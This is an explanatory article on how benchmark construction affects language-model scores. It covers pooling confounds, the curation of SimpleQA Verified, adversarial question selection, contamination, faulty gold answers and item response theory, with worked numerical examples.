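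To measure how well the gap predicts failure, Ellinger and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with the gap as its only predictor. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the regression on each part after fitting it to the other four. The area under the curve (AUC) was a modest 0.62, meaning that a randomly chosen failure had a higher predicted risk of failure than a randomly chosen correct response about 62% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

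### How combining benchmarks can create a difference

Correct and wrong responses can differ in granularity in combined data even if granularity has no effect within any benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks have 1,000 items each, and every gold answer is either fine (a Granuscore of 30) or coarse (a Granuscore of 70). Benchmark A is hard and has mostly fine answers, while benchmark B is easier and has mostly coarse ones.

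| | Correct, fine answers | Correct, coarse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Benchmark B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Both together | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

Within each benchmark, fine and coarse items are equally hard. In the combined data, coarse items look more than twice as easy, because most of them come from the easier benchmark. The gold answers have an average granularity score of 57.2 for correct responses and 47.6 for the others, and granularity predicts failure with an AUC of 0.62. An evaluator who saw only the combined data could conclude that coarser answers are easier, when the cause might be the question style, the rarity of the facts or the way the benchmark builders selected the items.

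In this example, the benchmark is a confound because it is related to both granularity and accuracy. A related mistake, called the ecological fallacy, is to infer from benchmark averages alone how a property affects individual items. Cross-validation does not remove the confound if each of the five parts contains items from every benchmark. Mann–Whitney tests on the combined data do not remove it either. Ellinger and colleagues report *p*-values below 10⁻¹² for the differences in granularity between outcomes, but the imaginary benchmarks would also give a very small *p*-value.

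The real benchmarks are similarly unevenly mixed. Judging by their sizes and mean accuracies, SQuAD and TruthfulQA supplied about 90% of the correct responses but only 61% of the others. Any difference in granularity between these two benchmarks and the two harder ones therefore contributes to the difference in granularity between correct responses and the others.

The uneven mix of benchmarks probably does not explain the whole difference. Gold answers for correct responses were about 11 to 14 points coarser than those for the rest, depending on how many of the rest were wrong and how many were not attempted. For the mix alone to produce that difference, gold answers in the two easier benchmarks would have to be roughly 37 to 47 points coarser than those in the two harder ones. That is nearly as large as the 49-point average difference between the finest and coarsest levels in GRANOLA-EQ.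 The estimate is rough because it uses average accuracies and treats each pair of benchmarks as one group, but it suggests that granularity may also be related to accuracy within benchmarks.

A proper test would compare items from the same benchmark. The simplest version would repeat the comparison of outcomes and the AUC calculation separately for SQuAD, SimpleQA and the other benchmarks. A better version would use a regression to predict whether each response is correct from granularity, word frequency and the other properties together, with a separate baseline for each benchmark. Ellinger and colleagues have released the datasets and precomputed resources for their experiments, so such an analysis should be fairly easy to run.

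Gu and colleagues have already tested the effect of frequency within individual benchmarks. They counted the training documents that support each answer, using a language model to check that each document answered the question. In both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the closed-book accuracy of their larger models was more than twice as high for answers with more than 50 supporting documents as for answers with 1 to 5. Differences between benchmarks cannot explain this result, but granularity might contribute to it, since a coarse answer such as a country may have more supporting documents than a specific one such as a village.

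## How the choice and checking of questions move the score

Benchmark builders decide not only what to ask about but also which questions to discard, which answers to accept and how strictly to grade. Haas and colleagues recorded how such decisions changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as they cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified. Single steps moved the score by as much as 2.8 points, but the final score was only half a point from the original.

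### How OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions

SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models answered incorrectly. For most of the benchmark's development, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of them with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. Because GPT-3.5 makes more mistakes, easier questions could qualify, which helped the benchmark distinguish between small models.

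To estimate how many faulty questions remained, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers reviewed these and found that the judge had misgraded 15 and the trainer was at fault in 13, for example by giving only a year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 were due to faulty questions, so the researchers put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Some of these questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for a distance without specifying driving or flying. Some had two correct answers. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

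The true error rate may be higher, because this check finds an error only when the third trainer disagrees with the gold answer. If all the trainers relied on the same mistaken source, they would agree on a wrong answer.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1, which on this benchmark is the harmonic mean of two percentages: accuracy, and the share of attempted items that the model answered correctly. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, it equals

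F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

F1 penalizes declined questions less than accuracy does, because a wrong answer adds twice as much to F1's denominator as a declined question. The two scores are equal for a model that attempts every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of SimpleQA Verified, and its F1 of 55.6% is almost the same as its accuracy of 55.3%.

F1 still encourages some guessing, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than about half the model's current F1. For example, a model with an F1 of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be correct.

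| Stage | Items left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar words | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
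| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept ranges for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all three filter models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The early stages removed near-duplicate questions. Haas and colleagues attribute these duplicates to badly designed incentives for the question writers. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, 2.7% of the set. It also had eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven about which *South Park* episode something happened in.

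Near-duplicates give one narrow topic too much weight and make a score less certain than it would be with the same number of independent questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%. With 4,326 independent questions, the margin of error is about 1.5 points. If the model instead knows either all 119 founding dates or none of them, those questions behave like a single question counted 119 times, and the margin roughly doubles to 3.1 points. Real models will fall between these extremes.

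Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 hardly changed when Haas and colleagues removed the near-duplicates, but they also favoured hard questions during these stages. When several questions shared a source page, they chose one at random from those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, or from the whole group if there were none. This preference should have lowered the score, so it may have offset a rise from removing the duplicates.

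In the next stage, Haas and colleagues dropped 809 questions, regardless of quality, because the publishers of the source pages had used controls that tell AI companies' crawlers what they may collect. The change in F1 implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 53% on the dropped questions and 55% on the rest. The gap is small even though models may have seen less of the text behind the dropped questions, possibly because the same facts also appear on other websites.

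### Balancing answer types and topics

Dates made up almost a third of SimpleQA's gold answers. The table compares its answer types with those Epoch AI lists for SimpleQA Verified.

| Answer type | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 32.8% | 22% |
| Person | 24.1% | 20% |
| Number | 15.3% | 19% |
| Place | 9.9% | 15% |
| Other | 18.0% | 25% |

A change of this size can move a score by a few points. If a model correctly answers 30% of date questions and 50% of all others, it scores 43.4% with SimpleQA's share of dates and 45.6% with the new share. A model with those two accuracies swapped would lose 2.2 points, so the gap between the two models would widen by 4.4 points.

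The mix of topics changed less. Science and technology fell from about 20% of the questions to 16%, and politics rose from 16% to 18%, becoming the largest topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell by one point at this stage, but the new mix may not have caused the fall, because Haas and colleagues again kept the hardest questions within each category.

People do not ask for dates, names, numbers and places in equal proportions, so a benchmark with equal numbers of each may not represent actual use. An evaluator who knows the intended use can reweight the items to match it.

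### Conflicting sources and strict grading

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose by 4.4 points over the next three stages, more than it changed in all the earlier ones.

Haas and colleagues compared the gold answers with the listed source pages and with the results of models that could search the web. They removed ambiguous questions and those whose sources supported different answers, and corrected gold answers and links where they could. These changes removed 101 items with non-numeric answers and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 54.0% to 56.1%. If the removals explained the whole rise, the model would have scored only about 31% on the removed items, losing points on questions that had no settled answer.

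They treated numeric answers differently because sources often give slightly different figures. They dropped 44 questions whose sources disagreed with the gold answer by more than 5%, then gave many of the remaining numeric answers an acceptable range. Small counts, up to about 50, required an exact match. The margin was roughly 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for most above 10,000.

The original instructions for the judge required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. For example, the gold answer to a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. A response of 8,333 was wrong under the old rule but is correct under the new one, which allows any number from 8,199 to 8,365.

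Accepting ranges of numbers raised F1 by 1.9 points, equivalent to about 20 more correct responses, without removing any items. Only 96 questions received a margin of 1% or 5%, so the stricter rule may have been rejecting about a fifth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to them. But the ranges also change what the questions test, because they give credit for approximate knowledge, as GRANOLA-EQ does by accepting coarser answers. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new rule accepts any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

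To find other weaknesses in the judge, Haas and colleagues had it grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. The judge graded inconsistently when a response added extra information, corrected an assumption in the question or indirectly declined to answer. The revised instructions tell the judge to consider only the part that answers the question, and to grade a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without settling on one. Grading such a response as incorrect would leave accuracy unchanged but lower F1.

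### A steady average with opposite shifts

Cleaning the questions had made the benchmark easier. To give developers about as much room for improvement as before, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all three filter models had answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 58.4% to 55.6%. These figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is stronger than the filter models, had answered about 71 of the 73 correctly.

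The 13 models tested averaged almost the same score on SimpleQA Verified as on SimpleQA, but some scored higher and others lower. The table shows the four statistically significant changes, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for comparison.

| Model | F1 on SimpleQA | F1 on SimpleQA Verified | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 55.6% | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 34.9% | −3.5 |
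| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3% | 28.3% | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9% | 33.3% | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1% | 18.7% | −4.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 23.4% | +2.9 |

Two pairs of models switched order between the original benchmark and the new one. Claude Opus 4 went from 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 to 5 points behind, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from 2.6 points ahead of o4-mini to 4.7 points behind.

Of the three models that lost ground, one is a filter model and the other two are successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is also a filter model. This would be expected if the filtering had selected questions that are especially hard for the filter models and their relatives. The evidence is not conclusive, because the mix of topics, the answer types and the gold answers changed at the same time. The Claude models also declined about two thirds of the questions, so a change in which questions they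 attempted could have moved their scores. Scoring all the models on a version cleaned in the same way but without the difficulty filters would show how much the filters contributed.

Differences of a few points matter when two models are close, but newer models have improved by much more than that. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the changes Haas and colleagues made could produce that gap of nearly 18 points.

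### Why selection against a model distorts comparisons

Adversarial selection means keeping or writing questions because particular models fail them. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 400 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them and B still scores 60%. The models were equally accurate on the full set, so the whole 60-point gap comes from the selection.

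In practice, models tend to fail the same questions. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and each model correctly answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Both models again score 60% overall. A fails 50 easy questions and 350 hard ones. If the errors are independent within each half, B correctly answers 45 of those easy questions and 105 of those hard ones, so it scores 150 out of 400, or 37.5%, on the selected questions. B's drop from 60% to 37.5% reflects a real increase in difficulty, but A's further drop to 0% occurs only because the questions were selected from those A failed.

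If A's errors were partly bad luck, A would do better on a second attempt. In this example, if chance alone determined which questions of each kind A failed, new responses would also average 37.5%. A builder who reports A's score from the responses used to select the questions will therefore make the benchmark look harder for A than it is.

The effect also depends on the rule. SimpleQA's trainers needed only one wrong response out of four, and the last stage of SimpleQA Verified removed only questions that all three filter models had answered correctly. If *k* filter models each have accuracy *p* and independent errors, and the builder discards only the questions that all of them answer correctly, each filter model's accuracy on the rest is

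(*p* − *p*ᵏ) / (1 − *p*ᵏ)

With *p* = 60%, this gives 49% for three models and 54% for four, while an outside model still scores 60%. FACTS Parametric used a much stricter rule and kept only questions that all five of its filter models had failed. Every filter model would score zero on the responses used for that selection.

Wei and colleagues recognised that their questions might be hard only for OpenAI's models, so they also tested Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 35.0%, slightly below GPT-4o's 38.4%, so the questions were also hard for models that had not been used to select them. The selection may still have affected the two models unequally, and GPT-4o's lead might have been larger on questions that were not selected against OpenAI's models.

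### Why selection collects faulty questions

A question with a wrong gold answer is very likely to survive adversarial selection, because the judge marks a model wrong for giving the true answer. Suppose 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong gold answers and the filter model correctly answers 80% of the others. Keeping only the questions it appears to get wrong leaves about 194 valid questions and 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%. If the filter model correctly answers 95% of the valid questions, the share rises to 38%, so builders who use a better filter model have to check the remaining questions more carefully.

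Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items in the original SimpleQA were faulty, but Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) from their version for ambiguity or conflicting sources. Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that three strong models failed, which may partly explain the difference. They also used different criteria, so selection need not account for all of it. They applied their last filter after removing these questions, which is the safer order.

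### The case for adversarial selection

Benchmark builders select hard questions mainly to leave room for scores to rise (headroom). If every leading model scores 98% or 99%, the benchmark does little to show which is better. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA because models had reached this point on older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Discarding easy questions makes differences between models more visible but does not by itself provide more evidence. Suppose two models answer the same 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and on the other 100, one gets 60 right and the other 40. Their scores are 96% and 94%. Without the 900 easy questions, they are 60% and 40%. The gap grows from 2 points to 20, but the models still disagree on the same questions. A paired statistical test, which uses only those disagreements, would give the same result in both cases.

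However, the smaller benchmark is cheaper to run, and the money saved can pay for more hard questions, which do provide new evidence. Builders can add such questions directly by writing ones that models fail, as SimpleQA's trainers did. They can also avoid much of the unfairness by using one group of models to choose the questions and comparing models from a different group.

### Filtering with 18 models in 2021

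Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these effects unusually thoroughly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their models are now old, and their tasks tested reading and commonsense reasoning rather than recall. In two of the four datasets, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

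They used an algorithm called AFLite to filter the test questions. It works in three steps:

1. A filter model, partly trained on the task, turns each example into a list of numbers.
2. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training examples, using only these numbers.
3. It discards the test examples that the classifiers usually get right, and repeats the process until few easy ones are left.

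Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models as the filter, then scored all 18 on every filtered set. Stronger filters produced harder sets for almost every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models changed from one filter to another, even excluding cases where a model was tested on questions it had filtered itself. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the questions may be so hard that all the models come close to guessing. On the two sentence datasets, the strongest filters left all the scores between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

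When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, almost all the tested models fell in the ranking on the filtered sets, usually by several places, and none rose. Chance cannot easily explain this pattern. The two versions were trained separately after pretraining, so the disadvantage extended beyond the exact version used as the filter.

The filters also kept a disproportionate number of disputed questions. Five people had labelled each test example in the sentence datasets, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed about the examples it kept. These examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment does not distinguish between these. Averaging over several filter models might make the rankings fairer, but would not solve this problem, because every filter tended to keep disputed examples.

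Phang and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effects when people write questions to fool a model, which is the method closest to SimpleQA's. On ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs collected this way, RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds written to fool it. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because only a few such datasets existed.

### Tests with current models

An August 2026 test shows that questions filtered against one model can remain easy for another. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers wanted legal multiple-choice questions that a model could not answer from the options alone. They filtered the questions until Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% when shown only the options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions, also from the options alone.

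This experiment measures clues in the answer options rather than knowledge, so its numbers do not apply to SimpleQA. But as in the example of models A and B, the filter model's low score is a poor guide to how hard the items are for another model. The study also found signs that the items lowered other models' scores more if those models tended to make the same blind choices as Haiku. This evidence comes from only 12 models, and one of them accounts for most of the relationship.

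Many recent benchmarks use a panel of models instead of a single filter model, and drop any question that more than a set number of them answer correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes scoring models on items chosen with the same models' responses as a form of circular analysis. It also explains that the study of near-tied rankings avoided this problem by choosing items with models from half of the developers and scoring models from the other half. Splitting by developer matters because, as Phang and colleagues found, leaving out only the filter model would still penalise related models.

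### Contaminated questions

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions and answers were in a model's training text. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training text included SimpleQA Verified. On a contaminated reasoning test, a model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. The problem is less clear-cut for factual recall, because a model that learned a fact from the benchmark does know it. The score is still misleading, because it no longer indicates how many similar facts the model knows.

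*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, most of which test reasoning or school subjects. A program searched the web for each question and its answer, and GPT-5 judged whether any result contained the item itself. The researchers then compared ten models' average accuracy on the items found online with their average accuracy on the rest.

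Across all items, accuracy was 81% on those found online and 76% on the others. Combining benchmarks can mislead here too, because accuracy was higher on the online items in only four of the 12 benchmarks. The table shows the five benchmarks with the largest share of items online.

| Benchmark | Items found online | Accuracy, found online | Accuracy, not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 76% | 78% |
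| MMLU | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| ARC | 39% | 90% | 87% |
| SAT | 24% | 74% | 79% |
| AQuA | 17% | 74% | 76% |

MMLU is the only benchmark where models score much higher on questions found online. Those questions may simply be easier, for example because they are common exam questions that many study websites copy. Appearing on the web is also only a proxy for appearing in a model's training text.

Comparing each original item with a paraphrase avoids these problems, because both versions require the same skill. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) used this method on 47 models and four benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, and tested it on models that researchers had contaminated by a known amount. The method separates the inflation that all models share from the inflation that differs between them. If contamination adds five points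 to every model's score, the ranking stays correct, but if it adds eight points to one model's score and two to another's, the gap between them changes by six. The study found that contamination rarely changed the order of the models.

Balepur and colleagues' results agree with this. Removing the items found online left all ten of their models in the same order.

### Badly written questions

Writing errors had a more consistent effect. Balepur and colleagues used language models to check each item against 19 rules from education research, such as giving only one correct answer and making the wrong options plausible. In all 11 benchmarks where a comparison was possible, models were less accurate on items that broke two or more rules. Overall accuracy was 75% on these items and 83% on the others.

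Discarding the items with two or more errors also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. The new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.93, compared with 0.99 for random subsets of the same size, so having fewer items does not explain the changes. However, the top four models were close together on the full set, scoring between 85.8% and 87.8%.

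These results do not prove that bad writing caused the errors, because badly written items may also cover harder material. The best automatic judge of writing errors also reached an agreement of only 0.53 with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the rules concern answer options, which SimpleQA does not have, but an unclear question can mislead a model in any format.

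Attempts to repair or strengthen a benchmark can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with wrong options written by a language model, lowered the ten models' average accuracy from 79% to 63%. But the share of items that seemed to have more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the gold answer is "zero" and one of the supposedly wrong options is "does not change". Some of the added difficulty therefore comes from faulty items. MMLU-Redux instead corrected gold answers and ambiguous questions, which raised average accuracy to 81%. Cleaning SimpleQA also raised accuracy.

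### Finding wrong gold answers from models' responses

Rare errors in the gold answers have little effect on most comparisons. If 3% of the gold answers are wrong, a model that truly answers 60% of questions correctly will score about 58%, and one that truly answers 50% correctly will score about 48.5%. The ranking stays the same and the gap barely shrinks. Errors matter much more when models answer nearly all the valid questions correctly, because the few faulty questions can then decide the ranking.

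*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared, but rose to second place after researchers removed or corrected the invalid questions.

Reading thousands of questions to find such faults takes a lot of work, so Truong and colleagues look for suspicious patterns in models' responses. For each question, they calculate the correlation between whether a model answers it correctly and that model's total score on the benchmark. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a valid question, so the correlation should be positive. If the gold answer is wrong, strong models lose the point by giving the true answer, while a weaker model may gain it by making the same mistake as the question's author.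 The correlation can then be zero or negative, and the method flags the question for an expert to check. They combine this with similar measures based on correlations between pairs of questions.

The method was applied to nine benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and safety. In the best case, experts confirmed clear faults in 84% of the flagged questions they reviewed. On GSM8K, each measure missed some invalid questions.

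The method assumes that all questions in a benchmark measure a single ability. A valid question can have a negative correlation if it requires an unusual skill that generally strong models lack. Adversarial selection can create the same pattern because it favours questions that a strong filter model fails, and weaker models answer some of these correctly. Experts should therefore expect more false alarms on a benchmark built this way.

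## Estimating question difficulty from model responses

To compare the difficulty of questions, evaluators have to estimate it from models' responses. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together, from one table of right and wrong answers. If stronger models answered some questions and weaker models answered others, IRT can correct for the difference. But the estimates depend on which models took part, and the usual formulas assume that the same questions are hard for all models.

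### Why the failure rate can mislead

The simplest measure of difficulty is the failure rate, the share of models that get a question wrong. If a group of strong models tries question P, a group of weak models tries question Q, and half of each group fails, both questions have a failure rate of 50%. But P is harder, because the models that tried it were stronger.

Real data often have this problem, because few collections of results include every model on every test. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected results for thousands of models from a public leaderboard, but many of the models had results for only some of the datasets.

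To correct the failure rates, an evaluator has to know how much stronger one group of models is than the other. The evaluator can estimate this from the questions that both groups tried. For example, the strong models might answer 88% of these questions correctly and the weak models 27%.

### One ability and one difficulty

The simplest IRT formula, the one-parameter logistic (1PL) or Rasch model, starts from the odds of a correct answer. If *P* is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are *P*/(1 − *P*). The formula assumes that these odds equal the strength of the language model divided by the hardness of the item. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

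log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *b*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, the logarithm of its strength, and *b* is the item's difficulty, the logarithm of its hardness. Solving for *P* gives

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

In the example, suppose every shared question has a difficulty of 0. The strong models' ability is then log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, and the weak models' ability is log(0.27/0.73), or about −1. Half of the strong models answered P correctly, so its difficulty is 2. Half of the weak models answered Q correctly, so its difficulty is −1. With these values, the formula predicts how each group would have done on the question it never tried.

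| | Shared questions (difficulty 0) | Question P (difficulty 2) | Question Q (difficulty −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models (ability 2) | 88% | 50% | 95% |
| Weak models (ability −1) | 27% | 5% | 50% |

If the groups are the same size and all the models had tried both questions, about 73% would have failed P and 27% would have failed Q.

With real data, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of responses. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. The researcher has to choose one, for example by setting the average ability to 0.

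When every model has tried every item equally often, the 1PL formula ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates, because an item's estimated difficulty then depends only on its number of correct answers. However, IRT changes the spacing between items. For a group of models that all have an ability of 0, failure rates of 50%, 90% and 99% correspond to difficulties of 0, 2.2 and 4.6.

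IRT therefore helps most when many responses are missing. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares simple averages with IRT in simulations, where the true ranking of the models is known. It reports that averages fail when many responses are missing and the items differ greatly in difficulty, while IRT recovers the ranking. But the simulated responses came from an IRT formula, which gives IRT an advantage it may not have with real models.

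### Discrimination and guessing

The two-parameter (2PL) formula adds discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Consider two models, one with an ability 1 above an item's difficulty and the other 1 below. If the item's discrimination, *a*, is 2, their chances of answering correctly are 88% and 12%. If *a* is 0.5, they are 62% and 38%, so a correct answer is much less useful for telling which model is stronger. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that many items with low discrimination had wrong gold answers. This fits with how Truong and colleagues find such errors, by looking for items that strong models answer no better than weak ones.

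Multiple-choice tests also need a guessing parameter, *g*, the chance of picking the right option without knowing the answer:

*P* = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

With four options, *g* is usually set to 0.25. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty then has a 62.5% chance of being right, and even a very weak model has a 25% chance. For open questions such as those in SimpleQA, *g* is close to zero.

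Estimating discrimination requires responses from many models. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun and colleagues compared the 1PL and 2PL formulas on 25 benchmarks, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The 1PL formula did better on 21 of them, and on the other four the 2PL estimates were numerically unreliable. Most of the benchmarks had responses from only 12 models, so this result does not show that all items discriminate equally well.

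In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding questions improved the estimates of the models' abilities but did little for the estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning from other researchers that even 30 models are too few to estimate question parameters well.

When every model fails an item, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. The best estimate is likewise negative infinity for an item that every model answers correctly. Both cases are more common when there are few models. Sun and colleagues avoided infinite estimates by assuming in advance that difficulties follow a bell curve centred on 0.

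### Putting two benchmarks on one scale

To compare the difficulty of two benchmarks, an evaluator needs questions that appear in both or models that have taken both. Without any overlap, adding 5 to every model's ability and every question's difficulty on one benchmark would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the evaluator cannot tell from the responses which benchmark is harder.

Suppose an evaluator fits the 1PL formula to each benchmark separately, and the models that took both benchmarks have an average ability of 1 on the first scale and −0.5 on the second. Adding 1.5 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale makes the two averages equal, so the item difficulties can be compared across benchmarks. If the benchmarks shared items, the evaluator would match the average difficulty of those items instead.

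Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks. They gave each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, rather than estimating a difficulty for every item, and fitted a formula like the 2PL to the percentage scores. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

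The researchers think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, and when nearly all scores are close to zero, it is hard to distinguish a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks AI prices adjusted for capability, deals with sparse data on recent benchmarks by fixing ten well-covered ones as anchors, so that the newer ones cannot distort the scale.

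Linking through shared models also assumes that a model's ability is the same on both benchmarks. If the shared models are better at sport than at science, a sport benchmark will look easier than it would with other models. Ho and colleagues found signs of such differences. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

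A single scale for several benchmarks can show progress where there was a decline. Amber-6.7B, an open model, became less truthful on TruthfulQA during training. When Hofmann and colleagues put TruthfulQA and five other benchmarks on one scale, the model's estimated ability rose, because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They therefore fitted each benchmark separately.

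Shared items can also fail to link two tests if their difficulty changes between them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of the same questions from MMLU and a mathematics benchmark. With the 2PL formula, the rank correlation between item difficulties in two languages averaged only about 0.47. Translated questions are therefore poor anchors for linking tests in different languages.

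The same five models answered all four factual benchmarks in Ellinger and colleagues' study, which meets the basic requirement for linking the benchmarks, but five models are too few to estimate the difficulty of each question reliably. These formulas also allow only right and wrong answers. If declined questions count as wrong, estimated ability, like accuracy, depends partly on a model's willingness to guess.

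### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Once each item has a difficulty, a benchmark can be described by how its items are spread from easy to hard. Sun and colleagues rescale the difficulties so that the easiest item in a benchmark is at 0 and the hardest is at 1. If *s*(*z*) is a model's expected accuracy on items of difficulty *z*, its score on *n* items is

*S* = (*s*(*z*₁) + *s*(*z*₂) + … + *s*(*z*ₙ)) / *n*

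This is the same weighted average as in the earlier table of models A and B, but with a continuous range of difficulty instead of two categories. A benchmark with many items near 0.2 mainly measures accuracy on fairly easy questions.

The evaluator may want a different mix of difficulties, called the target distribution. Sun and colleagues measure how far a benchmark is from its target using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target.

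For example, four items might have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. A uniform target would spread them evenly over the whole range, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Matched in order, the two sets differ by 0.125, 0.275, 0.325 and 0.125, an average of about 0.21.

### How much the mix can distort a gap

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much the wrong mix can change the gap between two models. Let *D* be the gap on the benchmark, *D*\* the gap under the target distribution and *W* the Wasserstein distance between them. Then

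|*D* − *D*\*| ≤ *L* × *W*

where *L* limits how quickly the gap between the two models can change with difficulty. If *L* is 0.5, the gap can change by at most 5 percentage points between items whose difficulties differ by 0.1.

The result follows from moving the items to their target positions. Moving an item by a distance *d* changes the gap at that item by at most *L* × *d*. The average distance moved is *W*, so the average gap changes by at most *L* × *W*.

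ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, has a distance of 0.178 from the uniform target. If *L* is 0.5, the distortion is at most 0.5 × 0.178 = 0.089, or 8.9 points. A model that leads by more than 8.9 points under the uniform target must therefore also lead on ScienceQA. The reverse also holds and is more useful in practice, because evaluators observe the benchmark gap. A 10-point lead on ScienceQA could not be reversed under the uniform target, but a 5-point lead could.

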